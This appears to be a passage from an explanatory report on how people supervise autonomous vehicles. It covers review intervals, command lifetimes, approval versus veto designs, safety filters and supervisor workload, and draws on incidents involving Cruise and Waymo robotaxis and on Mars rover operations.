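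The volunteers in the second experiment were 18 to 31 years old, with an average age of about 24, and about a third had some military experience. They counted as "experienced" because they had all used the simulator in an earlier experiment at least a month before. They searched slightly more of the area and were slightly busier than people who had just been trained, although neither difference quite reached statistical significance. Professional supervisors with years of practice could behave quite differently.

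In the first experiment, people with gaming experience worked with the planner more and did better. But Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that frequent gamers were more likely to trust the automation too much. Gamers encouraged to start with less trust performed 10% better than those encouraged to start with more. A company that hires gamers because they respond well to prompts may also have to teach them when to doubt the plan.

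### One plan a day on Mars

The people who supervise a Mars rover have much less choice about how often they step in. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. *NASA Mars Perseverance completes first Autonav drive* (Oitzman, 2021) points out that this delay makes it impractical for a person to drive a rover in real time.

Mars rovers typically receive a plan about once per sol, the Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes. The signal delay alone would allow several exchanges a day, but a rover's data mostly reaches Earth through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day, and people then need hours to study the images and prepare new commands. A rover that can drive only over ground its team has already checked has to stop where that ground ends and wait for the next plan.

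NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, can continue driving by itself. Its AutoNav software looks for hazards in camera images and chooses a path around them. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav evaluated 88% (about 15.6 km) of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year, which lasts almost two Earth years. The previous record was 2.4 km, set by the rover Opportunity over 14 years.

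The share may have risen since then. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* quotes Hiro Ono, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), who said in December 2025 that more than 90% of the journey had relied on autonomous driving. This figure and the 88% may measure different things, because a rover can evaluate the ground without choosing the whole route. The software looks up to about 15 metres ahead.

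NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports much longer drives, with records of 347.7 metres in a single day and about 700 metres without human review. It credits the rover's two computers, which work together to let the rover make decisions as it drives.

Perseverance's crossing of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in the summer of 2023 shows how the rover and its team divide the work. Going around would have taken weeks, so the team sent the rover straight through. The planned route was 520 metres, but according to NASA, the rover drove 759 metres, mostly because AutoNav steered around rocks too small to see in the orbital images used to plan the route. The crossing took six sols of driving, which the team estimates was 12 fewer than the older rover Curiosity would have needed.

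The rover drove nearly 50% farther than the team had expected, but the error did little harm because the plan only had to specify the destination. A supervisor who steps in once a day can set a destination but can't choose a path between rocks that nobody has seen yet.

Better driving also makes each plan go out of date sooner. A team member said in the same NASA release that something they see in the distance on one sol may be in front of the rover, or even behind it, on the next. Scientists who want to inspect a rock therefore have to ask for a stop before the rover passes it. The team still plans once per sol, but the rover now covers much more ground between plans, so the team has to decide more in advance.

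Human planners normally choose the waypoints that a rover drives between. In December 2025, JPL had generative AI choose them for drives on the 8th and 10th, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. These two drives were a demonstration and don't show that the method has become routine. The change affects who does the work of the outer loop more than how fast the loop runs. Software might prepare a plan in less time, but the rover would still have to wait for a chance to receive it.

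### Setting the rate

Most supervisors of vehicles on Earth can choose how often they step in. To set this interval, the designer needs to know how long a plan stays good, how long a review takes, and how long the vehicles take to carry out a change. We can use the dispatcher's district as an example again, with assumed numbers.

To find out how long a plan stays good, the designer can take old plans and have the planner calculate a new one for every minute that followed. A plan has expired when the new one is clearly better. OPS-USERS used a margin of 10%. Some margin is necessary because, as Cummings and colleagues point out, a planner will count even a 1% improvement as better when a person would be content with the existing plan. If the dispatcher's plans last 40 minutes on a quiet afternoon and 25 minutes in the evening rush, reviews during the rush should be no more than 25 minutes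 apart.

The minimum time between reviews depends on how long the system takes to settle, which here is how long the taxis take to reach a new district. If that is up to 15 minutes, reviews should be at least 15 minutes apart, unless the display shows which taxis are already on their way.

An interval of 20 minutes satisfies both limits and is also the interval the cost model gave. The designer then checks whether the supervisor has time for it. If a review takes 3 minutes, including understanding the situation, one district takes up 15% of the supervisor's time and four take up 60%. That is under the 70% mentioned earlier but leaves little time for anything unexpected.

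Sometimes no interval works. If taxis need 30 minutes to arrive but a plan stays valid for only 25, each plan will be out of date before the taxis have carried it out, however fast the dispatcher works. The company could divide the city into smaller districts to shorten the journeys, plan from a forecast of demand, or let software move the taxis and have the dispatcher set only its limits.

A fixed schedule also handles sudden events badly. If a concert ends early just after a review, the dispatcher should not wait 20 minutes to respond. An event should override the schedule when waiting would lose more taxi time than an extra review, which loses 20 taxi-minutes in the example. If an event leaves 5 taxis in the wrong place 10 minutes before the next review, waiting would lose 50 taxi-minutes, so the system should alert the dispatcher at once. If the next review is only 2 minutes away, waiting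 would lose 10 taxi-minutes, so the system can hold the alert until the review.

The supervisor should hear about dangers such as a flooded road immediately, whatever schedule this calculation gives. For everything else, the system can combine alerts that arrive close together, since a storm could otherwise produce one for every taxi in the city. It can also enforce a minimum time between alerts, much like the dwell time between changes of mode.

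Most fleets need scheduled reviews as well as alerts, because an alert works only if the software can detect the event. If a new office building slowly changes where people want to travel, or a sensor measures the wrong thing, the software may never trigger an alert. Regular reviews give the supervisor a chance to notice these problems.

The supervisor can then adjust the interval within the limits, in this case between 15 and 25 minutes during the rush hour. The default deserves as much care as the limits, because many dispatchers will never change it if they behave like the volunteers in the 2012 experiment.

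Once the system is running, the designer can use its records to judge whether the interval between reviews suits the supervisors. If supervisors often open the planning screen between reviews, the interval may be too long, or they may disagree with the planner's goals. If they approve almost every plan unchanged, the interval may be too short, or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, the designer can include a few plans with obvious mistakes in a simulator session and count how many the supervisors catch.

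## Designing what passes between supervisor and vehicle

A supervisor can step in at the right moment and still cause an accident, because the vehicle may misinterpret the instruction or carry it out after the scene has changed. The designer therefore has to specify what each message means, how long it stays valid and what the vehicle checks before acting on it.

### Messages to the vehicle

Supervisors mostly send five kinds of message. A goal sets a destination, a path gives the vehicle a line to follow, and a limit caps its speed or keeps it out of an area. An approval lets the vehicle carry out a plan it has proposed. An answer supplies a fact the vehicle could not establish by itself, such as whether a person in the road is a police officer.

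The lifetimes in this table are assumptions for a robotaxi.

| Message | Example | How long it stays valid | What the vehicle checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Go to the north depot | Until the car arrives or gets a new goal | A legal route exists and the battery will last |
| Limit | Stay below 30 km/h in this district | Until a supervisor lifts it | No stricter limit applies |
| Path | Pass the lorry along this line | 30 s | The line starts where the car is now, and nothing is in the way |
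| Approval | Cross the centre line to pass this lorry | 60 s, for one use | The plan is the one the supervisor saw, and the road is clear |
| Answer | The officer is waving you on | 5 s | The officer is still making the same gesture |

A message's expiry should leave the vehicle in the safer state. An expired approval does, because a car without approval waits. But a car speeds up when a speed limit lapses, so a limit for an icy district should last until someone lifts it.

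An approval can last much longer if it leaves the fast-changing part of the decision to the car. Passing a lorry might mean driving 30 metres on the wrong side of the road, which takes 7.2 seconds at 15 km/h. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in that time, so the road has to be empty for at least 130 metres. A camera image showing 150 empty metres is sufficient grounds for pulling out for only about 1.4 seconds after it is taken. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to reply therefore can't usefully tell the car that the road is clear, but can permit it to cross the line once its own sensors show a clear road. That permission may hold for minutes.

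The car can judge the age of a reply if it stamps each image with the time on its own clock and the supervisor's software copies the latest stamp into the reply. This works even if the clocks at the two ends disagree. Replies also need serial numbers because the network may deliver them in the wrong order. If a supervisor sends "go" and then "stop", but "stop" arrives first, the car has to ignore the "go".

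Companies have published little about their own rules. The robotaxi company May Mobility wrote in its reply to Senator Markey that its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands, but did not say how long a command stays valid. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that its car checks its surroundings as it carries out a manoeuvre, whatever the remote agent has suggested.

### Messages to the supervisor

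The vehicle reports its state, planned actions, confidence, and feasible actions to the supervisor. When a Motional car needs help, it stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace with another path. The proposal shows the agent how the software has interpreted the situation and provides a plan that the car can carry out.

Confidence figures help only if they match the results. When a car reports 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. A supervisor who sees "90%" next to answers that are wrong half the time will either trust the car too much or learn to ignore the number.

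Intent is hard to judge from a vehicle's movements alone, because the movement comes after the decision. In the cruise control example, the driving force was K · (r − v), where r is the set point, v is the speed and K is the gain. Call this force u. Anyone who knows u, K and v can work out what speed the controller is aiming for, long before the car reaches it:

r = v + u / K

*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) used the same reasoning in a simulation of someone watching a controller follow a moving target. The observer estimated the target about 30% more accurately with the controller's command than without it.

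They then tested the idea on ten people. Each participant watched three moving targets and a cursor on a screen and had to say which target the cursor was following. A human operator, standing in for the automation, moved the cursor with a joystick. In one condition participants saw only the screen. In another they could also see a joystick that moved with the operator's, and in the third they rested a hand on it.

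| What the participant had | Time spent on the right target | Average delay in noticing a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Screen and sight of the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Screen and touch of the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

Touch was significantly more accurate than sight, but neither differed significantly from the screen alone. Some participants found the visible joystick distracting or ignored it. The operator tracked the targets worse in both joystick conditions, which made the participants' task harder and may have hidden some of the benefit.

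This is weak evidence about how to design robotaxi displays. The participants were of student age, the trials lasted 90 seconds, and a fleet supervisor can't keep a hand on every vehicle's controls. The experiment does suggest that showing more data doesn't automatically help, particularly when it competes with something else the supervisor is watching. Drawing the intended path on the camera image might avoid that competition, but a company would have to test this with its own supervisors.

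### A blocked lane, step by step

The following exchange assumes the same 20-second response as before, plus 0.2 seconds for the network.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car has stopped behind a lorry. It sends images and a proposed path that crosses the centre line. |
| 3 s | The supervisor notices the call. |
| 13 s | The supervisor sees that the lorry is unloading and that nobody is near the cab. |
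| 18 s | The supervisor decides on a path closer to the lorry, to leave more room for oncoming traffic. |
| 19 s | The lorry driver opens the cab door and climbs down into the gap. |
| 20 s | The supervisor sends the path, stamped with the time of the image at 18 s. |
| 20.2 s | The car receives the path, detects a person and an open door in the way, and rejects it. It reports the reason and stays where it is. |
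| 27 s | The supervisor sends an approval instead: cross the centre line when the way is clear, at no more than 15 km/h, within the next 60 seconds. |
| 40 s | The driver shuts the door and walks to the back of the lorry. |
| 46 s | An oncoming van passes, and the car pulls out. |
| 54 s | The car is back in its lane and reports that it has passed. The approval ends. |

The rejected path was only 2.2 seconds old, well within its 30-second lifetime, so an expiry time alone would not have protected the lorry driver. The car also has to compare the path with what its sensors detect now. The sensor check can also miss a change. If a police officer waves the car on and then raises a hand to stop it, the road ahead may be empty in both cases, and the car could wrongly obey the old answer, although a short lifetime reduces that risk.

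The car should also report why it rejected the path. If it had reported only "rejected", the supervisor might have sent the same path again. After two or three rejections, the software should stop repeating the request and involve someone else. Motional sends staff to the car when its agents cannot resolve a problem remotely.

Supervisors may spend less time on simple obstructions as the software improves. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and the share has since fallen to about 6% because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. More of the remaining calls are probably about what something means, such as a gesture or a temporary sign, and the car's sensors are less able to check the supervisor's answers to those questions.

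### Approval or veto

In the lorry example, the car does nothing until the supervisor agrees. Researchers call this management by consent. Under the alternative, management by exception, the automation announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it in time.

The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor is silent. Let p be the chance that the automation's proposal is wrong, W the harm from carrying out a wrong proposal, and M the harm from failing to carry out a right one. If nobody responds, a veto system causes an average harm of pW and an approval system causes (1 − p)M. Approval is therefore safer when

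pW > (1 − p)M

If 2% of proposals are wrong, a wrong action has to be more than 49 times as harmful as a missed one. Crossing the centre line easily meets this threshold, since a mistake could kill someone and waiting delays the vehicle by a few minutes. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues give shutting down a near-critical nuclear reactor as a case where a veto can work well. An unnecessary shutdown is mostly expensive, while a late one could be a disaster.

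The experiments that Cummings and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. In studies from 2002 and 2004, Ruff and colleagues had people control up to four drones and found that approval led to better performance, awareness of the situation and trust than a veto did. Cummings and Mitchell (2006) found that a veto could improve performance when operators had to schedule and carry out high-level tasks for several drones. Performance under approval could also fall sharply as the workload rose.

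Workload may explain part of the disagreement. If each drone sends a proposal every two minutes and each approval takes 10 seconds, four drones use a third of the operator's time and twelve use all of it, so an arrangement that suits four drones can fail with twelve. But Cummings and colleagues caution that the studies are hard to compare, because they differed in how much of the flying was automated and even in what they counted as control.

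Requiring operators to approve a computer's proposals doesn't guarantee that they check them. Dunlap and colleagues (2006) tested an approval system for four, six and eight armed drones. Operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and under the higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones. Cummings and colleagues think a veto system makes automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it, more likely.

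The Patriot missile system, which killed three people when it shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, was designed to fire unless an operator vetoed the launch. The operator had about 15 seconds to notice the computer's decision, find a reason to doubt it and act. More time might not have helped without a second source of information, because an operator whose screen wrongly shows an enemy has no reason to intervene.

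Requiring approval would at least have meant that a confused or silent operator did not fire. It would also have carried a serious risk, because a missile that gets through can kill many more than three people. In the formula above, W and M are both very large and the decision depends heavily on p, so estimating p from tests in which the displays worked is dangerous.

A designer can also use both arrangements in the same vehicle. A robotaxi might announce that it will take another route in 30 seconds unless the supervisor objects, since the supervisor can reverse a bad route choice later. But it should wait for approval before it drives onto the wrong side of the road. Either way, the display has to make clear what will happen if the supervisor does nothing.

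### When no answer comes

The vehicle needs rules for when the supervisor is busy, when the network fails, and when a reply arrives after it has expired.

To help the car detect a lost connection, the control room can send it a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The car treats the link as lost after it misses several in a row. If the control room sends one heartbeat per second and the network loses 1% of them at random, a car that reacts to two misses in a row will have a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If it waits for three, false alarms will come about 12 days apart. Real networks tend to lose several signals together, for instance when a car enters a tunnel, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

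Three seconds is acceptable for a car that drives itself and only occasionally needs advice. It is far too long for remote driving, because a car at 10 mph would travel 13 metres with nobody in control before it began to brake. Sending ten heartbeats a second, with the same rule of three misses, would cut this to 1.3 metres.

If the link works but nobody answers, the car might pass the request to another supervisor after 30 seconds, look for somewhere to pull over after two minutes, and call for someone to come to it after ten. These times are assumptions, and they depend on where the car is waiting. The car should end up in a state where it can stay without much risk, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The fallback manoeuvre is how it gets there.

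Motional and the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro both told Senator Markey that their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if the connection fails. His office points out that this assumes a vehicle can get off the road without the advice it was waiting for. A car that asked for help because it could not find a way past an obstruction may not be able to find a way to the kerb either. Designers should therefore ensure that a car has a fallback before it enters a place where stopping would be dangerous. For example, it should not start crossing a railway unless there is room for it on the far side.

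Different vehicles need different fallbacks. A Mars rover can usually wait until the next plan arrives. A drone cannot hover for long, so it may have to fly home or land. A robotaxi can stop almost anywhere, but it may block an ambulance, and many robotaxis stopping at once can block a district.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying stopped in a traffic lane, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

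The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise with the engineering firm Exponent, and Cruise published the report in January 2024. The engineers found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. The robotaxi would cover 6 metres in less than 2 seconds at its top speed during the manoeuvre, and in about 7 seconds at a quarter of that speed, so a supervisor who needs 20 seconds to understand a scene and reply could not have prevented the movement. After the crash, Cruise recalled its 950 robotaxis and changed the software to keep the car still after certain kinds of crash.

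A Waymo car behaved differently when it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to the NTSB, the car braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The scene was easier to judge than the one in San Francisco, because the child had already got up and walked to the side of the street, but the car still did not move until a human had dealt with the emergency.

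Staying put has risks, since another vehicle may hit the stopped car, and a car on fire should not remain next to people. But after a collision with a person, the software often cannot establish where that person is, so waiting is the better default unless the vehicle detects a specific danger in staying. The designer also has to consider what happens if the software misjudges the type of collision. In San Francisco, the software misidentified the crash, and pulling over would have been a reasonable response to the type of crash it had identified.

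### Safety filters

A safety filter is a program that checks each command just before the vehicle carries it out and changes any that would lead to danger. It applies the same checks to a remote supervisor's commands as to those from the vehicle's own planner. Engineers try to keep the filter much simpler than the planner so that they can test it thoroughly.

One common design uses what is called a control barrier function. Let h be the distance between the car and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The filter allows the car to approach at speed v only if

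v ≤ α · h

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. The distance h shrinks at the rate v, so it can never shrink faster than α · h. As the car gets closer it has to slow down in proportion, and it never enters the safety margin.

With α = 0.5 per second, the car may drive at up to 10 m/s when h is 20 metres and up to 5 m/s when h is 10 metres. At 10 metres, the filter reduces a supervisor's request for 8 m/s to 5 m/s but passes a request for 3 m/s unchanged.

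The designer also has to check that the car can brake hard enough to follow the limit. Following it exactly requires a deceleration of α · v, which is 5 m/s² at 10 m/s. On ice, where the car may manage only 2 m/s², the same filter works only up to 4 m/s. A filter can also be too strict. If a car stops inside the margin around a badly parked van, the filter may never let it move again unless the design permits a smaller margin at walking pace.

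The calculation works only if the software has detected the obstacle. In the Cruise crash, the software had lost track of the woman, so such a filter would have had no distance to measure. The filter also enforces only the rules that engineers have programmed. If the road is physically clear, the formula allows a car to drive past a stopped school bus.

### The school bus in Austin

In most American states, drivers in both directions on an undivided road must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to load or unload children. The rule exists because a child may step out from behind the bus, where neither drivers nor sensors can see them.

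NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out had stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus.

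The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The design of the question may have contributed to the agent's mistake. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. Two separate questions would have made the agent look at the bus and the lights in turn, and might have exposed the mistake. Four drivers had behaved as if the signals were off, which may also have misled the agent.

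Markey's office contrasted the incident with the assurances that all seven companies had given it. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi will ignore advice that is dangerous or does not match the actual scene, even if an agent works from outdated images or sound. Nuro wrote that its software is designed to override dangerous inputs. Waymo gave a weaker assurance, saying that its system can reject suggestions if it considers this appropriate, so the system could still accept a bad one.

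The staff report also raises the question of whether the agent held a US driving licence. Waymo requires only a local licence from its overseas agents, but this agent was in Michigan. The office suspects that the agent saw a delayed picture, but that is also an unlikely explanation, because the car had been stopped in front of the bus while several other vehicles went by.

The companies' assurances are more plausible for paths than for answers. A car can compare a suggested path with the obstacles its sensors detect. But it asks a factual question because its own software is unsure, so it has less to compare the answer with. That doesn't mean it should simply accept the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents are wrong 2% of the time. After the agent says "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

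(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

This chance is far too high for the car to proceed. If a second agent independently says "No", the chance falls to about 0.4%. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so the second answer could lower the chance by much less. The NTSB's account does not explain how Waymo's software weighed the agent's answer against its own sensor data.

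Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains that some cars stopped for a bus and then moved off too early because the software had misjudged them to be in the bus's way. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the January incident in Austin, in which a person rather than the software caused the car to abandon a correct stop.

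The recall report notes that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses. A safety filter could therefore have been working perfectly during each of these violations.

Waymo responded to the NTSB's findings by saying it appreciated the agency's work, according to World Auto Forum's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave a fuller defence when the investigation opened in January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes him as saying that the cars safely pass through thousands of school bus encounters every week, and that the company is confident they perform better than human drivers around buses. Five other cars passed the same bus that morning, so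 the human standard is not high. But Peña gave no violation rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers, and Waymo did not explain in either response why the car accepted a wrong answer.

The problem seems to have continued after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). That is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because a citation requires police or a bus camera to record the violation. It is unclear how many of the incidents involved a remote agent.

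A safer design would require stronger evidence to leave a stop than to remain in one. The car could stay stopped if a single agent says the signals are on, but require more than a single "No" before moving while its own sensors still indicate a stop arm or flashing lights. It could also wait for the bus to leave. Loading usually takes a minute or two, so even an unnecessary stop causes little delay.

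## Working out how many vehicles one person can supervise

A company saves little by automating its vehicles if it needs a supervisor for each one. How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on how long each runs without help, how long a person takes to help it, and whether the vehicles need help at different times or all at once.

### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before it can work alone again. From the averages of these two times, robotics researchers calculate the fan-out, which is the number of vehicles one person can serve in turn:

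fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 9.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of a person's attention. Each robot takes up half a minute in every 10, so one person can serve 20 of them.

The result is only as accurate as the two times used to calculate it. If the robot starts to slow down after 5 minutes but doesn't stop until 9.5, the fan-out is 20 if the slow running is acceptable and 11 if it isn't. Interaction time also has to include the time the supervisor spends working out what the robot was doing. If this adds 10 seconds to each visit, the fan-out falls from 20 to about 15.

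### Waiting for attention

One person can serve 20 robots only if the robots need help one after another, with no overlaps or gaps. In practice, two will sometimes need help at once, and one has to wait. At other times none needs help, and the supervisor can't use that idle time to handle later problems in advance.

The table shows the effect for the same robots, using a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around their averages.

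| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 7 s |
| 10 | 48% | 21 s |
| 12 | 57% | 29 s |
| 15 | 70% | 45 s |
| 20 | 87% | 93 s |
| 25 | 96% | 178 s |

With 20 robots, the supervisor is idle 13% of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits an average of a minute and a half for half a minute of help. To keep the average wait under 30 seconds, the company can assign the supervisor at most 12 robots. Going from 20 robots to 25 nearly doubles the wait, while the supervisor answers only 11% more requests.

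Vehicles wait much less when supervisors share a queue. Suppose half-minute requests arrive at random from a large fleet. A single supervisor who is busy 90% of the time keeps vehicles waiting for 4.5 minutes on average. In a pool of 70 supervisors who are each just as busy, the average wait is about a second, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. Waymo has such a pool, and explained in its letter to Senator Markey that agents return to the pool after each request and do not watch particular cars.

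The drawback of a pool is that it can become overloaded with little warning. Cars get almost instant answers until nearly every agent is busy, and then the queue grows quickly.

### Estimates from experiments

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares the largest number of vehicles one person managed under nine sets of simulated conditions. The software waited for consent under "approval" but not under "veto".

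| What the person controlled | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Human | Human | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Approval | Human | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Human | Approval | 2 |
| Drones, studies of 2002 and 2004 | Approval or veto | Approval | 4 |
| Armed drones, study of 2006 | Approval | Approval | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Approval | Choice of options, or approval | 5 |
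| Search munitions | Automatic | Approval or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Automatic | Approval | 12 |
| Airliners, by an air traffic controller | Veto | None | 11 |

Cummings and colleagues see two steps in these numbers. People managed four or five vehicles when they had some help with navigation and the software needed their approval for mission decisions. They managed eight to twelve only when the software had more autonomy in at least one of the two loops.

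The pattern is not that clear. The drones in the 2002 and 2004 studies sometimes navigated under a veto system, and operators still managed only four. Two of the three highest numbers, the 12 missiles and the 8 search munitions, come from weapons that fly fast and do not return, which leaves little time or fuel for a human to intervene. Those operators may have managed more vehicles largely because each one required less intervention. The researchers also assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies that were not designed to compare them.

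In most of the studies, experts watched the operators and judged whether they were coping. One study of armed drones instead calculated a penalty that included fuel, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would get much worse beyond about five drones, but that the penalty would be lowest with two to four. A designer who gives people as many vehicles as they can manage may therefore be giving them too many.

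### How busy a supervisor can be

Another approach is to limit utilisation, and researchers often put the limit at about 70%. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace this figure through several studies. In 1978, Schmidt modelled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70%. A 2010 experiment with several drones and planning software gave similar results.

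Queueing could explain Schmidt's result without any special limit in the human mind. When one person serves a random queue, the average wait is u / (1 − u) times the length of a task, where u is the utilisation. The wait is one task length at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70% and nine at 90%. It rises steeply, with no threshold at 70%.

Lee and colleagues did not find a threshold in their own experiment either. Twenty-eight people from a student community, with no air traffic control experience, set the speeds of simulated aircraft to keep them apart. They worked in stretches of one to four minutes, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. Their chance of failing to prevent a collision rose steadily with the share of time they had been busy since their last break began, from about 28% when that share was a third to about 36% when it was 90%.

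This test had no quiet sessions for comparison, because everyone was busy 90% of the time overall. Utilisation also rose with time since the last break, so the extra errors might have come from going longer without a break rather than from being busier.

So 70% is a sensible planning limit but not a proven cliff edge. For the delivery robots, it means 15 per supervisor instead of 20. In a large pool, vehicles hardly wait at all at 70%, and the better reasons for the limit are to reduce errors and keep some capacity in reserve. (Very low utilisation has its own problem, boredom.)

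### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers, about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Most had power again by midday on Sunday, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote agent before going. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the power cut, that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

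The trouble built up over several hours. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped at first, but that the scale of the power cut became a problem as it continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco, which reported on the hearing, explains that the cars made more and more requests as they met more dark junctions.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the mayor kept texting about blocked streets. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had reported were clear.

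The company had waited partly because the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. It also wanted passengers to reach their destinations, so it did not cancel trips immediately.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (the exact figure was 1,593). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so each car stopped about twice on average. Some accounts describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which conflicts with the spokesperson's figure. Waymo had earlier refused to disclose the number, claiming it was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this.

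The stoppages also hindered emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that a stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). People had to move just over 60 of the cars in person.

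CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. This does not fit well with Waymo's account, because a car without a connection could not have added to the backlog of requests. The two explanations could both be true in different parts of the city. CBS also reports that Waymo said its system was overwhelmed.

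### Why an average can mislead

A simple model shows how a well-staffed company can fall so far behind on requests. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet had over 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent. Waymo withheld the number of requests, so the model's other inputs are assumptions.

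Suppose that on an ordinary day 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The cars then send 50 requests a minute. Since 70 agents can answer 140 a minute, they are busy 36% of the time. The fan-out is about 121 cars per agent, so having one agent for every 43 cars looks like generous staffing.

If the cars ask independently, the number of requests per minute will usually stay within about 15 of the average and will practically never reach 140. Someone who studied months of these records might conclude the company employed too many agents.

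A power cut makes hundreds of cars send requests for the same reason at the same time. Suppose 800 cars each request confirmation after every 3 minutes of driving and stand still until they get it. Their fan-out is 7. The other 2,200 cars send about 37 requests a minute. If the agents still answer all of these, they can answer 103 a minute from the 800, so each of the 800 gets an answer every 7.7 minutes. It drives for 3 of those minutes and stands still for 4.7, or 61% of the time, so about 490 cars are standing in the road at any moment.

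| Situation | Agents busy | Time each affected car stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 70 agents | 36% | Under 1% |
| Power cut, a request after every 3 minutes of driving, 70 agents | 100% | 61% |
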